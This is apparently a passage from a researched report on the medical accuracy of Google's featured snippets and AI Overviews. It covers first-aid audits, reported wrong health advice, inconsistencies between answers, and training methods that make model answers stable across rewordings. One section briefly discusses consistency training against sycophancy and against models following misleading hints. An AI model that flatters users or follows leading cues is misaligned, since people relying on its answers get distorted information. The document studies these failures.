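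For each search, they collected any featured snippet and the first ten items under "People also ask", a section of related questions with short answers that Google also copies from web pages. They excluded 66 of the 98 items, mainly because the items did not address the original search. This is partly to be expected, since "People also ask" is supposed to offer related questions. After removing duplicates, they had 27 answers to assess, of which at most ten could have been featured snippets.

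Both researchers compared each answer with a checklist based on the 2020 first-aid guidelines of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. They marked each instruction as complete, incomplete or absent in the answer, then did the same for the web page the answer came from. The percentages in the table are averages over the instructions for each emergency, from the lowest-scoring emergency to the highest.

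| Measure | Google's answers | Source pages |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction given in full | 0.0% (choking) to 19.5% (seizure) | 16.7% (chest pain) to 47.6% (bleeding) |
| Instruction given at least in part | 10.0% (chest pain) to 25.0% (not breathing) | 26.7% (chest pain) to 60.0% (choking) |
| Advice to call emergency services | 3 of 27 | 22 of 27 |

Seizure answers scored highest for complete instructions, but on average each instruction appeared in full in only about a fifth of them. None of the seizure answers advised checking the person's breathing after the seizure and starting CPR if necessary. For choking, no answer gave any instruction in full, and only one of the five advised encouraging the person to cough.

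These percentages measure how much of the checklist an answer covered, not the share of answers that were correct. A short snippet cannot include every step in a guideline, and a long page will cover more. The gap in the last row is harder to excuse, because advice to call an ambulance takes only a few words. If the three answers that mentioned calling for help all came from pages that also mentioned it, Google's answers left out an emergency number given on nineteen of the source pages.

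All three answers gave 911, the American emergency number, although the searches were set to the United Kingdom, where it is 999. One source page gave 111, which is the emergency number in New Zealand but a non-emergency health line in most of the United Kingdom.

Birkun and Gautam think the source pages did better because Google's software quotes one passage word for word that closely resembles the search, and cannot select the relevant instructions from the whole page. They call this explanation only probable and did not test it, but it would also explain the seizure snippet.

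The researchers also found that 18 of the 27 answers included advice that was potentially harmful or unsuitable for an untrained person, such as using baking soda for chest pain or applying a tourniquet for bleeding. That count depends partly on which guideline one follows. They counted rolling someone onto their side during a seizure as contrary to the guidelines, but the CDC recommends doing this gently. Some of the bad advice may have come from the source pages, several of which contained potentially harmful recommendations.

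The study is small and did not count how often an answer reversed the meaning of its source, so it can't show whether the seizure error was a rare accident. It does show that Google's first-aid answers often left out important context more than a year after that error, even if this usually made an answer incomplete rather than reversing its meaning.

A larger audit found a similar lack of warnings outside emergencies. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined the results of 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. Featured snippets appeared in 33% of them. Human reviewers judged 89% of the snippets relevant to the search, but found medical safeguards in only 7%. Relevance is a weak test of safety, since a list of things never to do during a seizure is highly relevant to a question about seizures.

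## How AI Overviews answer medical searches

An AI Overview is newly written text with links to several pages, not a copied passage like a featured snippet. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,481 overviews on health questions. The overviews averaged 283 words, and those with any links cited an average of 8.5 pages.

A model that writes a new answer can avoid the fault in the 2021 seizure snippet. If it receives a list together with its heading, it can write "Do not hold the person down" as a full sentence. But it can also introduce errors that copying cannot, such as wrongly combining claims from different pages. For example, if one page states that paracetamol is usually safe with an ulcer and another states that ibuprofen is usually safe for a headache, the model could write that both are usually safe with an ulcer, which neither page states.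 A reader can check a snippet by finding the copied words on the source page and reading the text around them, but a sentence in an overview may not appear on any page, so the reader has to judge whether the linked pages support it.

An AI Overview's single written answer makes it harder to notice that sources disagree. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argues that a page of varied links, from hospitals to patient forums, let people check one source against another. It reports that clicks to websites have fallen by 40% to 60%.

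How often an overview appears depends on the kind of search. The search marketing company Ahrefs found that 44.1% of medical searches produced one, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Overviews appeared for 84% of the baby care and pregnancy questions that Hu and colleagues tested, and for 96.4% of the longer health questions in Agnoli and colleagues' audit.

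### Wrong answers and changing answers

Press reports about AI Overviews mix three kinds of failure, which need different tests.

| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | Compare it with medical guidance |
| The answer changes when someone repeats the same search | Run the same search several times |
| The answer changes when someone rewords the search | Run each wording several times and compare the wordings |

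Overviews vary a good deal even when the search is worded the same way, so a difference between two overviews is brittleness to wording only if the rewording caused it. Hu and colleagues note that Google commonly rephrases an overview for an identical search, while snippets usually stay the same. Part of the variation may come from the search step, which can fetch different pages from one day to the next and so give the model different text.

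### The Guardian's investigation

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that AI Overviews had given misleading medical advice. According to Search Engine Journal, the newspaper ran a range of health searches and showed the results to charities, medical experts and patient groups.

The most serious example was advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Other experts objected to advice on psychosis and eating disorders, and to an overview that listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer.

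No published evidence shows that the model gave this diet advice because it missed a "not", even though the advice was roughly the opposite of what patients need. The model could, for example, have applied general healthy-eating advice to people with cancer, or drawn on pages about pancreatitis, another disease of the pancreas for which doctors often recommend eating less fat. Someone would need the pages that Google fetched and the text that the model received to tell these explanations apart.

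Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* reports that AI Overviews answered searches such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with lists of numbers, without explaining that normal values depend on age, sex, ethnicity and other factors. Someone with serious liver disease might compare their results with the list, conclude that they were healthy and put off seeing a doctor.

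The Guardian also found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, drawn from different sources. Because the search itself didn't change, this isn't evidence of brittleness to wording. The press accounts don't report how many searches changed or how often the medical advice itself was different. Search Engine Journal points out that this variation means people can't reliably check a reported overview by running the search again.

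#### Google's reply

Google disputed the findings. It told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", that the overviews it could assess linked to reputable sources, and that the "vast majority" were factual and helpful. After a review by its own clinicians, it added that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate".

Google and its critics could both be right about the liver tests, because a range can be correct for one laboratory and one group of patients but still mislead a person outside that group. That defence doesn't work for the pancreatic cancer advice, which Jewell considered wrong in itself. A link to a reputable source doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since the 2021 seizure snippet also linked to a reliable hospital page.

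Google also argued that overviews are about as accurate as its other search features, including featured snippets. That is a low standard for medical questions, given how much unsuitable advice Birkun and Gautam found in the first-aid answers Google copied from websites.

### Removing overviews by phrase

On 11 January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google had stopped showing overviews for two of the liver searches. Two days later, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that both searches now led to short excerpts from ordinary results. Similar searches still produced overviews.

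| Search | AI Overview after the removal |
|---|---|
| what is the normal range for liver blood tests | No |
| what is the normal range for liver function tests | No |
| lft reference range | Yes, at first |
| lft test reference range | Yes, at first |
| normal range of Vitamin B12 | Yes, on 13 January |

"LFT" is short for liver function test. Business Standard credits reporters with trying the reworded searches, while Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) credits Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust. ETV Bharat's *Google Pulls AI Overviews For Some Health Queries After Accuracy Concerns* (2026) reports the vitamin search and also found overviews for blood pressure and cholesterol. Those three searches are on different questions, so they show only that the removal was narrow. The two "lft" searches show that rewording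 a search could get around the removal.

Google writes an overview and decides whether to show it in separate steps. The change in what people saw when the wording changed looks like brittleness, but it may have come from the decision to show an overview rather than from the writing. Hu and colleagues found direct evidence of the separate steps in 2025, when 157 of the results pages they collected had an overview in the underlying code that Google kept hidden from users. Reviewers judged 16% of the hidden overviews to have low relevance to the search, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and many of the hidden overviews contained material against abortion or vaccination.

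If Google blocked the liver overviews by listing particular phrases, "lft reference range" would get through because it was not on the list, even if the model gave the same answer to every wording. Android Authority reported that the reworded search brought up the same incorrect summaries, so the model was, if anything, consistent. Even a model perfectly robust to wording would have repeated its bad answer for every phrase that Google had missed.

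Google does not comment on individual removals, so the idea that it uses a list of phrases is an inference from the results. A program that judges each search by its meaning could also have missed the abbreviation. Either way, the failure was in the decision to show the overview, and is not evidence of a fault in the model that wrote it.

Blocking the whole topic would catch more rewordings but would also remove good answers. The block would also have to cover Google's other products. Hindustan Times' *Google quietly pulls AI summaries for select medical search queries* notes that people could still ask the blocked questions in AI Mode, Google's separate chat-style search.

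Google withdrew another health feature in March 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes 'What People Suggest,' Expands Health AI Tools* (2026) reports that the feature used AI to organise health advice from online discussions. Google gave a different reason for this removal, saying it was part of a "broader simplification" of the results page and unrelated to safety or quality.

### Where the warnings appear

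Google has said that AI Overviews "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". In February 2026, Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that no such disclaimer appeared when people first saw the medical advice. According to Roya News' *Investigation Reveals New Risks for Google Users*, the disclaimer appeared in smaller text, and only after people clicked "Show more".

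Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted by Gregory, argues that a disclaimer interrupts people's automatic trust in an answer. He adds that the risk comes from users as well as the model, because users may misjudge their symptoms or leave out something important, as many participants did in the Oxford trial.

In August 2026, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that Google had started to expand some overviews automatically. This could show the disclaimer without a click, but it also pushes the ordinary results, which people might use to check the answer, further down the page.

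The text of an overview can also advise people to see a doctor. Hu and colleagues call this advice a safeguard and found it in 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets, counting both firm advice ("it's crucial to consult") and suggestions. These figures are low, but there is no agreed standard for which questions need a safeguard. A parent who asks how long baby acne lasts, for example, may not need one.

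The more recent audit used questions for which physicians had decided when people should seek care. For the 413 questions about emergency referral, 94.9% of the overviews recommended care with the right urgency. Safeguards may therefore be more common where they matter most, although the two audits used different questions and took place 17 months apart. The other 5.1%, about 21 overviews, did not recommend care with the right urgency, and even one such failure could be serious.

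### When the overview and the snippet disagree

Hu and colleagues ran their 1,508 searches on 8 and 9 April 2025, from a New York address and without logging in to Google. Most of the questions came from a public record of real Bing searches. For 322 of the searches, Google showed an AI Overview and a featured snippet on the same page, so the researchers could compare the two.

| Kind of inconsistency | Whole answers | Highlighted parts only |
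|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatch, such as a missing condition | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

The paper's summary gives the total for whole answers as 33%. That is 33% of the 322 pairs, or about 104 searches, not 33% of all 1,508. The second column matters for people who read only the words Google highlights.

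Direct contradictions were rare, at about six pairs. In one, the question was whether feta is unsafe during pregnancy. The overview warned that it can be, while the snippet listed feta among foods that are safe to eat. The researchers explain that feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, bacteria that can cause a miscarriage. Mentioning pasteurisation could have reconciled the two answers.

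Some of the other mismatches are mild. The overview said babies can start eating cereal at around six months, and the snippet listed infant cereals among the foods a child can eat by seven or eight months, which can both be true. For how long baby acne lasts, the overview gave a few weeks or months and the snippet a few days to a couple of weeks. That difference might worry a parent in the third week but is unlikely to cause harm.

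If two answers to the same search are inconsistent, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. It also doesn't measure brittleness, because the wording of the search stays the same while the answers come from two different systems, one of which copies existing text while the other writes its own.

### Asking whether something is safe or unsafe

In the same audit, Hu and colleagues directly tested the effect of wording by writing each of 157 yes-or-no questions in a neutral, a positive and a negative form. For example, "Can infants have juice?" became "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" The facts are the same in all three cases, so an overview should not stress the benefits of juice to one parent and the dangers to another.

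In 118 cases, all three forms produced an overview. Two people then judged whether each of the 354 answers dealt mainly with benefits, mainly with harms, or with both equally. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of the question and the slant of the answer (χ² = 8.24 with 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.08).

The audit compared three forms of the same question and found no clear effect of wording on the slant of the answers, a result that deserves as much attention as its more alarming figures. Earlier studies of AI search engines had reported that answers tend to agree with the slant of the question, but they did not hold the topic constant. People may ask whether something is unsafe mostly when it is dangerous, which would produce the same pattern even if the wording had no effect. Comparing different forms of one question removes that problem.

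The result doesn't rule out a small effect. The published figures give a Cramér's V of about 0.11, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The statistical test also treated the 354 answers as unrelated, although they came in sets of three on the same topic. A test that compared the answers within each set would have been better at detecting small shifts.

Slant is also only one part of an answer. If two overviews both stressed the risks of a medicine but gave different doses, the coders would have recorded no change. They also did not check whether the opening "yes" or "no" fitted the question. An overview that replied "Yes, juice is fine" to the question about whether juice is unsafe would have counted as positive about juice, even though the "yes" did not fit the question.

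In this test, as in the liver searches, wording most clearly affected which features Google displayed. Google showed an overview for about 86% of the neutral and negative questions, but for 76% of the positive ones. It showed snippets for 48% of the negative questions and 25% of the neutral ones.

### Marking overviews against physicians' criteria

Agnoli and colleagues tested whether AI Overviews gave good medical answers. From 16 to 18 September 2026, they entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench into Google. HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote marking criteria for each health conversation. An answer gains points for meeting some criteria, such as stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses points for meeting others, such as recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

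The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews because they had 3,474 usable ones and 41,180 criteria to check. On average, the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored much higher for accuracy (54.2%) than for completeness (21.6%), and even the accuracy points they lost were mostly for missing content. Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark, whose criteria were meant for chatbot replies, which are somewhat longer.

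Among the 2,065 overviews for which physicians had named a specific claim to avoid, 22.2% (about 458) contained a claim they had flagged as inaccurate or potentially harmful. One advised checking a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The rate among the other 1,409 overviews is unknown because nobody had listed a claim to avoid. The 22.2% is therefore not the share of all medical overviews that are dangerous, also because some of the flagged claims were inaccurate but not harmful.

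In a more general check for any factual error, 93.4% of 861 overviews passed, a much better result. But 28% of those that passed contained a claim that the physicians had specifically flagged. A grader that checks for errors in general seems to miss many that it finds when given specific errors to check for.

The reliability of the 22.2% figure depends on how well GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The researchers compared its grades with physicians' on 3,000 older chatbot responses, and it agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.707 versus 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that comparison used HealthBench's 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations. The 22.2% comes from criteria written for individual questions, and the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 applied them.

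The questions were also unlike most searches. Their median length was 31 words, and many combined several messages from a conversation into one query. When the researchers repeated their main analyses on 1,714 shorter questions, the average score for accuracy and completeness was 39.6%, close to the 39.3% for the full set.

Agnoli and colleagues asked each question in only one wording. If an overview contained a dangerous claim, the system might have made that claim for every wording or only for that one. Both cases would count the same toward the 22.2%, so the figure measures error but not sensitivity to wording.

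### Whether the linked pages support the overview

The researchers also checked the overviews against the pages they cited. The 3,474 overviews contained 24,060 statements, but only half could be tested.

| Kind of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had a link and could be checked | 12,175 | 50.6% |
| Factual claim with no link | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |
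| Could not be settled because a linked page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |

HallOumi, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim, found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements. To test HallOumi, two people checked 100 statements by hand. HallOumi had recognised 51 of the 67 statements that they judged supported, and 30 of the 33 that they judged unsupported. It was too strict, so the researchers corrected its result:

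$$p=\frac{o+\mathrm{sp}-1}{\mathrm{se}+\mathrm{sp}-1}=\frac{0.471+0.909-1}{0.761+0.909-1}\approx 0.567$$

Here p is the estimated true share of supported statements and o is the share that HallOumi classified as supported. The sensitivity, se, is 51/67, and the specificity, sp, is 30/33. The formula gives an estimate that cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction relies on only 100 hand-checked statements.

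The choice of questions and grader also matters. Agnoli and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which only 11% of claims lacked support. That study used simpler, non-medical searches and a different model as the grader, so the gap between the two results can't be attributed to medicine alone.

An unsupported statement has a faulty citation, but it may still be true. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the linked pages advised. Like the 22.2%, the support figure comes from one wording of each question. It measures whether the linked pages support an overview, not whether a typo or a "not" would change the answer.

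Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results, and they cited commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline more often than ordinary search did. The cited pages scored slightly lower than the top five on four of six measures of credibility. In 2025, Hu and colleagues had found a pattern more favourable to overviews. Among the most frequently linked sites, social media and online shops made up 17% of the links in overviews and 35% of those in ordinary results. They compared overviews with all the ordinary results on the page, where Reddit was common, not just the top five.

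In the audit, overviews whose links supported their claims scored no better for accuracy and completeness than those whose links did not (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews with no links scored 40.4%, and those with links scored 39.2%.

One possible reason is that Gemini answers largely from its training and makes little use of the pages. Another is that the system writes the answer first and then looks for links that fit it. The researchers could not test either explanation, which would require comparing overviews with Gemini's answers to the same questions without a search. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google published a document on attribution and factuality in its AI search features, which covers how it selects links. If Google adds some links after the text is written, a reader who follows one can check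 whether the page agrees with the advice, but not where the advice came from.

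## What makes answers more stable

Developers can make answers more stable at several points, from when someone types a question to when they read the reply. Researchers have tested some of the measures in the table, while others are still proposals.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Correct or rewrite the question | Tested in search systems |
| Ask several versions and combine the answers | Tested on classification and multiple-choice tasks |
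| Train on varied versions | Tested, mostly on small open models |
| Test many wordings before release | Standard statistics, but the result depends on which wordings the testers choose |
| Keep headings attached to extracted lists | Proposal |
| Check that the answer and its source agree on "do" and "do not" | Proposal |
| Withhold an answer when versions disagree | Proposal |
| Let outsiders record and report harm | Proposal |

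### Correcting or rewriting the question

A corrector replaces words that the user probably mistyped before the query reaches the search step. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for physicists at CERN's ATLAS experiment that uses a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to do this. The model also rewrites follow-up questions as complete ones, replacing words like "it" with what they refer to. The assistant's keyword search then drops stop words, very common words such as "the". Standard lists of stop words often include "not", so this step can remove a negation from the query.

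A small spelling corrector built for one kind of search can beat a general language model. *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (2026) reports that such a corrector left 11.6% of characters wrong, compared with 27.2% for a language model, and took less than 4 milliseconds. The corrector tried to correct only 72% of misspelled queries, while the language model tried to correct 99%. Its developers wanted it to be cautious because they consider a false correction worse for users than a missed typo. *GUIDE* (2026), on a corrector for Chinese searches, makes the same judgement about search suggestions.

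A false correction could be dangerous in medicine. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety. In an invented example, someone types "hydrolazine" and a corrector that favours popular searches could change it to "hydroxyzine". The system would then give a well-sourced answer about the wrong drug. GUIDE improved its results by considering only replacements that look or sound like the typed text, but many drug names look and sound alike.

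The music corrector has a list of verified corrections for popular queries, and this list overrides the model. A medical service could keep a similar list of drug names and ask the user to choose when two names are close. Looking up related text first is less reliable, because a misspelled query can fetch the wrong text. *RAIR* (2025) suggests that this causes some false edits in Chinese sentences.

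A prompt can be reworded as well as corrected. Xie, Liang and colleagues compared 132,000 versions of prompts in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and found that results were more stable when prompts used specialist terms and explicit instructions. Scores also varied less for prompts with higher averages, though scores near the maximum have little room to vary. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which a small model rewrote questions into wording that a larger model handled better. This raised accuracy on several kinds of task, but every question had to be rewritten first.

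A rewriter can also leave out a fact, as GPT-4 did when it rewrote patients' cases. The ATLAS assistant has a more aggressive rewriter, but its developers left it off by default.

### Asking several versions and combining the answers

A system can ask a model the same question in several wordings or layouts and return the most common answer. If there are only two possible answers and each of three versions has an independent 20% chance of producing the wrong one, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). Voting increases the error rate when each version is more likely to produce the wrong answer than the right one. If each has a 60% chance of producing the wrong answer, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, and the answer looks more trustworthy because several versions produced it.

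In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for making models less sensitive to layout. They used eight small open models and 52 tasks, then tried majority voting with two large models on ten of the tasks.

| Model | Accuracy without and with voting | Spread between layouts without and with voting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% → 74.2% | 4.5 → 2.8 points |
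| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% → 62.5% | 3.2 → 1.8 points |

Voting across prompt layouts reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Without voting, the spread on some tasks reached 8 to 10 points. Voting across five layouts takes five times as many model runs as using one.

On the small models, the researchers averaged the probabilities from different layouts instead of counting votes. This significantly reduced the spread in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout can outweigh several good ones. Suppose three layouts give "paracetamol" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, with the rest going to "ibuprofen". Paracetamol wins the vote by two to one, but its average probability is 0.38, so averaging picks ibuprofen.

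#### Correcting a layout's bias

Batch calibration takes much less computation because it needs no extra model runs. It works out how much a layout favours each answer across a batch of questions, then subtracts that amount. Suppose a model sorts patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine", and the average log-probabilities over the batch are −0.5 and −1.5. For one message they are −0.7 and −1.1, so the model would choose "urgent". Subtracting the averages gives −0.2 and +0.4, so the choice becomes "routine".

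Batch calibration raised average accuracy in all eight small models and significantly reduced the spread in six. But it assumes that the answers should be fairly evenly balanced. If most messages in the batch really are urgent, it treats the imbalance as bias and may wrongly mark some as routine. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the examples, its average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2. It also works only for classification and needs the model's probabilities, which commercial providers don't always supply.

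Seleznyov and colleagues also recommend choosing the permitted answer with the highest probability instead of letting the model write one. For Gemma 2 9B, this cut the standard deviation across layouts from about 16 points to 1.5. Hua and colleagues found the reverse for the same model when a judge scored the written answers. Scoring probably explains the difference, because Seleznyov and colleagues required written answers to match the answer key exactly.

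### Training on varied versions

Combining answers requires extra computation for every question, whereas training requires it only once. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model answers more consistently after training on the same question in several formats. The ulcer question could appear in the paper's four formats as follows.

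| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which painkiller is safer with a stomach ulcer? (A) ibuprofen (B) paracetamol |
| True or false | Paracetamol is safer than ibuprofen with a stomach ulcer. |
| Fill in the blank | Of ibuprofen and paracetamol, the safer one with a stomach ulcer is ____. |
| Open | Is ibuprofen or paracetamol safer with a stomach ulcer, and which one? |

The researchers took 11,842 questions from six benchmarks and had language models write three versions of every question in each of four formats. A model counted as solving a question in a format if it answered at least two of the three versions correctly. The table shows results for GLM4-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. The last column shows what share of the questions solved in at least one format were solved in all four.

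| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| All questions in four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| A random 30% in four formats | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| The least consistent 30% in four formats | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The multiple-choice training used as much data as the two 30% versions, so the gain in consistency came from the variety of formats, not from more training data. Expanding every question takes four times as much data as multiple choice alone, and expanding 30% of them takes 1.9 times as much.

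Training on all four question formats raised accuracy from 47.7% to 52.7% on multiple-choice questions and from 62.6% to 77.5% on true-or-false ones. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 24.8% to 32.5%, and on open questions from 26.6% to 34.2%.

The consistency figures look low partly because a lucky true-or-false guess counts as solving a question in one format. A fairer check uses only the questions that the model solved as fill in the blank, the hardest format. It also solved 49% of these in the other three formats before training and 60% afterwards. Lucky guesses on the true-or-false and multiple-choice versions can still raise both figures.

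The share of questions solved in all four formats also rose in Llama-3.1-8B, from 6.7% to 13.4%, and in the larger GLM4-32B, from 26.0% to 31.1%. GLM4-32B without this training was more consistent than GLM4-9B with it. On a separate benchmark, GLM4-9B's accuracy rose by about one point or less in each format, so most of the gain may be limited to questions like those in the training set.

Rewriting can also put errors into the training data, and a model trained on them could learn wrong answers. When people checked a sample of rewrites, their ratings for whether each rewrite kept the right answer averaged 91.7%.

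#### Extra objectives and conflicting updates

Other methods add a term to the training objective that penalises different outputs for different wordings of the same prompt. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared this approach with training on varied wordings alone. They trained four small models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 from other tasks. The extra term seldom helped more than varied wordings did, because the models became more consistent on questions like those in training but not on new tasks. After every kind of training, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40% to 57% of performance.

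The most reliable method kept each training batch to a single wording style. It raised the smaller Llama model's score with the worst wording from 0.21 to 0.36, on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the correct answer. Different wordings often push the same parameter in opposite directions, so mixing them in one batch cancels part of the training.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, addressed this conflict by keeping only the updates that agree with the majority direction for each parameter. When training could change all of a model's parameters, this nearly halved the variation across wordings for individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. These models, like most in the other training studies, had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may gain less. Noise-augmented training, the remedy for typos, had mixed results.

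#### Consistency when the answer comes from a search

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a study from Capital One and the University of Maryland, measures how much of the inconsistency between answers to different wordings of a question comes from the search step and how much from the model. A language model judged whether the answers agreed, and the average score on trivia questions was 77.8 out of 100. When every wording used the same documents, the score rose to 88.5. On harder questions that combine several facts, it rose from 48.2 to 69.7. Differences in the search results caused much of the inconsistency, but not all.

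The researchers then trained the model to answer consistently. The model wrote several answers to each of several wordings of a question, and the researchers rewarded each answer for resembling the answers to the other wordings. Training made the answers more consistent without lowering accuracy. Comparing all the answers takes a lot of computation, with 720 comparisons for a single question that has five wordings and six answers to each, so the researchers compared only a sample.

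The researchers measured resemblance by shared words and phrases, which does little to catch a missing "not". "Hold the person down" and "Do not hold the person down" share four words in the same order. The researchers also warn that a model can consistently repeat the same wrong answer. For questions with short answers, they added a reward for accuracy, but long answers often have no single correct version to reward.

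### When training for sameness does harm

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer to two versions of a prompt. The model can do this by interpreting both prompts correctly or by ignoring the difference between them. Ignoring the difference is appropriate when it is only a typo, but can cause errors when it is a word that changes the meaning, such as "not".

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that consistency training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less responsive to irrelevant cues, such as a leading question. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested what models learn from this training. They used four methods to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". The hint was wrong in 80% of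 the training questions.

All four methods made both models less likely to follow wrong hints, but also less likely to follow correct ones. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the drop for correct hints was 1.1 to 1.4 times the drop for wrong ones. In the eighth, Llama followed wrong hints almost as often as before but still lost much of the benefit of correct ones. In training, the hint came at the beginning of the prompt. When it came at the end instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect.

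A model that ignores a user's hints, even correct ones, might be behaving sensibly, because a hint is not evidence. Ignoring the word "not" is different because the word is part of the question. Gupta and colleagues did not test negation, but a model that learns to disregard small edits could plausibly disregard "not" as well. The risk is greater if the training data mistakenly gives the same answer to opposite questions, such as "Which painkiller is safe?" and "Which painkiller isn't safe?"

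A natural remedy is to train on both pairs that have the same answer and pairs that have different answers. ALiT, the training method for negation, does part of this by strengthening the effect of "not" while keeping ordinary answers stable. *Position* (2026) argues that consistency should be a training goal, but that models should still use context that matters.

Achieving both goals is difficult. When Gupta and colleagues changed one method's training answers to account for whether the hint was correct, this mainly weakened the protection against wrong hints. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested a method that pulls together the internal vectors of prompts with the same meaning and pushes apart those of prompts that only look similar. It separated the two kinds of prompts well when the text included the answer, but hardly at all when the model had only the question.

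### Testing many wordings before release

A release test should estimate how often harmless changes alter an answer. Suppose that each rewording has a 5% chance of flipping the answer, independently of the others. The chance that *n* rewordings reveal at least one flip is

$$P(\text{at least one flip})=1-0.95^n$$

With ten rewordings, the chance is 40%, so a team that tried ten and found no flips would have learned little. To reach 95%, the team needs

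$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

or 59 rewordings.

Real rewordings aren't independent. Ten versions from the same program may all share a sentence structure or keep the same key word, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Some questions are also much more sensitive to rewording than others. Suppose that for one question in ten, half of all rewordings flip the answer, and for the other nine, none do. The average flip rate is still 5%, but ten rewordings of one randomly chosen question would reveal a flip only about 10% of the time. Using 59 rewordings would do no better, because the question is probably one of the stable ones. Rewording 59 randomly chosen questions once each would reveal a flip 95% of the time.

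Sadrieh found that 54% of the variation in individual results came from the interaction between wording and question. A wording that works well on one question can therefore fail on another, so testing a prompt on a few questions doesn't show that it will work on the rest.

A practical test would use many questions with a few varied rewordings of each. In the invented example, five rewordings would expose a fragile question 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). A medical service could take 300 questions and write seven versions of each: the original, five harmless rewordings and one that should reverse the answer. Running each version five times would help separate brittleness from random variation, and would require 10,500 answers. The test should also vary the position and length of any irrelevant text, since results for one position or length often don't hold for another.

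A test needs a version of the question whose correct answer is reversed, because checking only that answers stay the same would not catch a model that ignores "not". Gupta and colleagues compared four methods that earlier studies had tested only with wrong hints, placed where they had appeared in training. Those studies therefore did not measure the loss of help from correct hints or the effect of a hint's position. Training on the test's own rewordings can also make a model look robust, so a team should keep some of them out of training.

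### What a search product can add

To help prevent errors like the 2021 seizure snippet, a search product could store every list item with the headings above it, so that "Hold the person down" becomes "Do not: hold the person down". It would then keep the two together whenever it copied, shortened or summarised the item. This needs little computing, but it can fail if the software attaches the wrong heading, as Google's did when it put "Advertisement" above an ordinary snippet.

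A second check could compare the answer with its source. For each instruction in the two texts, a program would record the action and whether the text recommends it or warns against it, then block the answer if it disagrees with the source. Embeddings are too insensitive to negation for this. A language model could compare both texts, but even the best chat model in the NevIR tests ranked only 77.3% of the pairs correctly. The developers of the ATLAS assistant tried having a separate model judge answers and request new ones. This worked best when the judge was a different model from the one that wrote the answer, but they left it out of the working system because it added delay and complexity.

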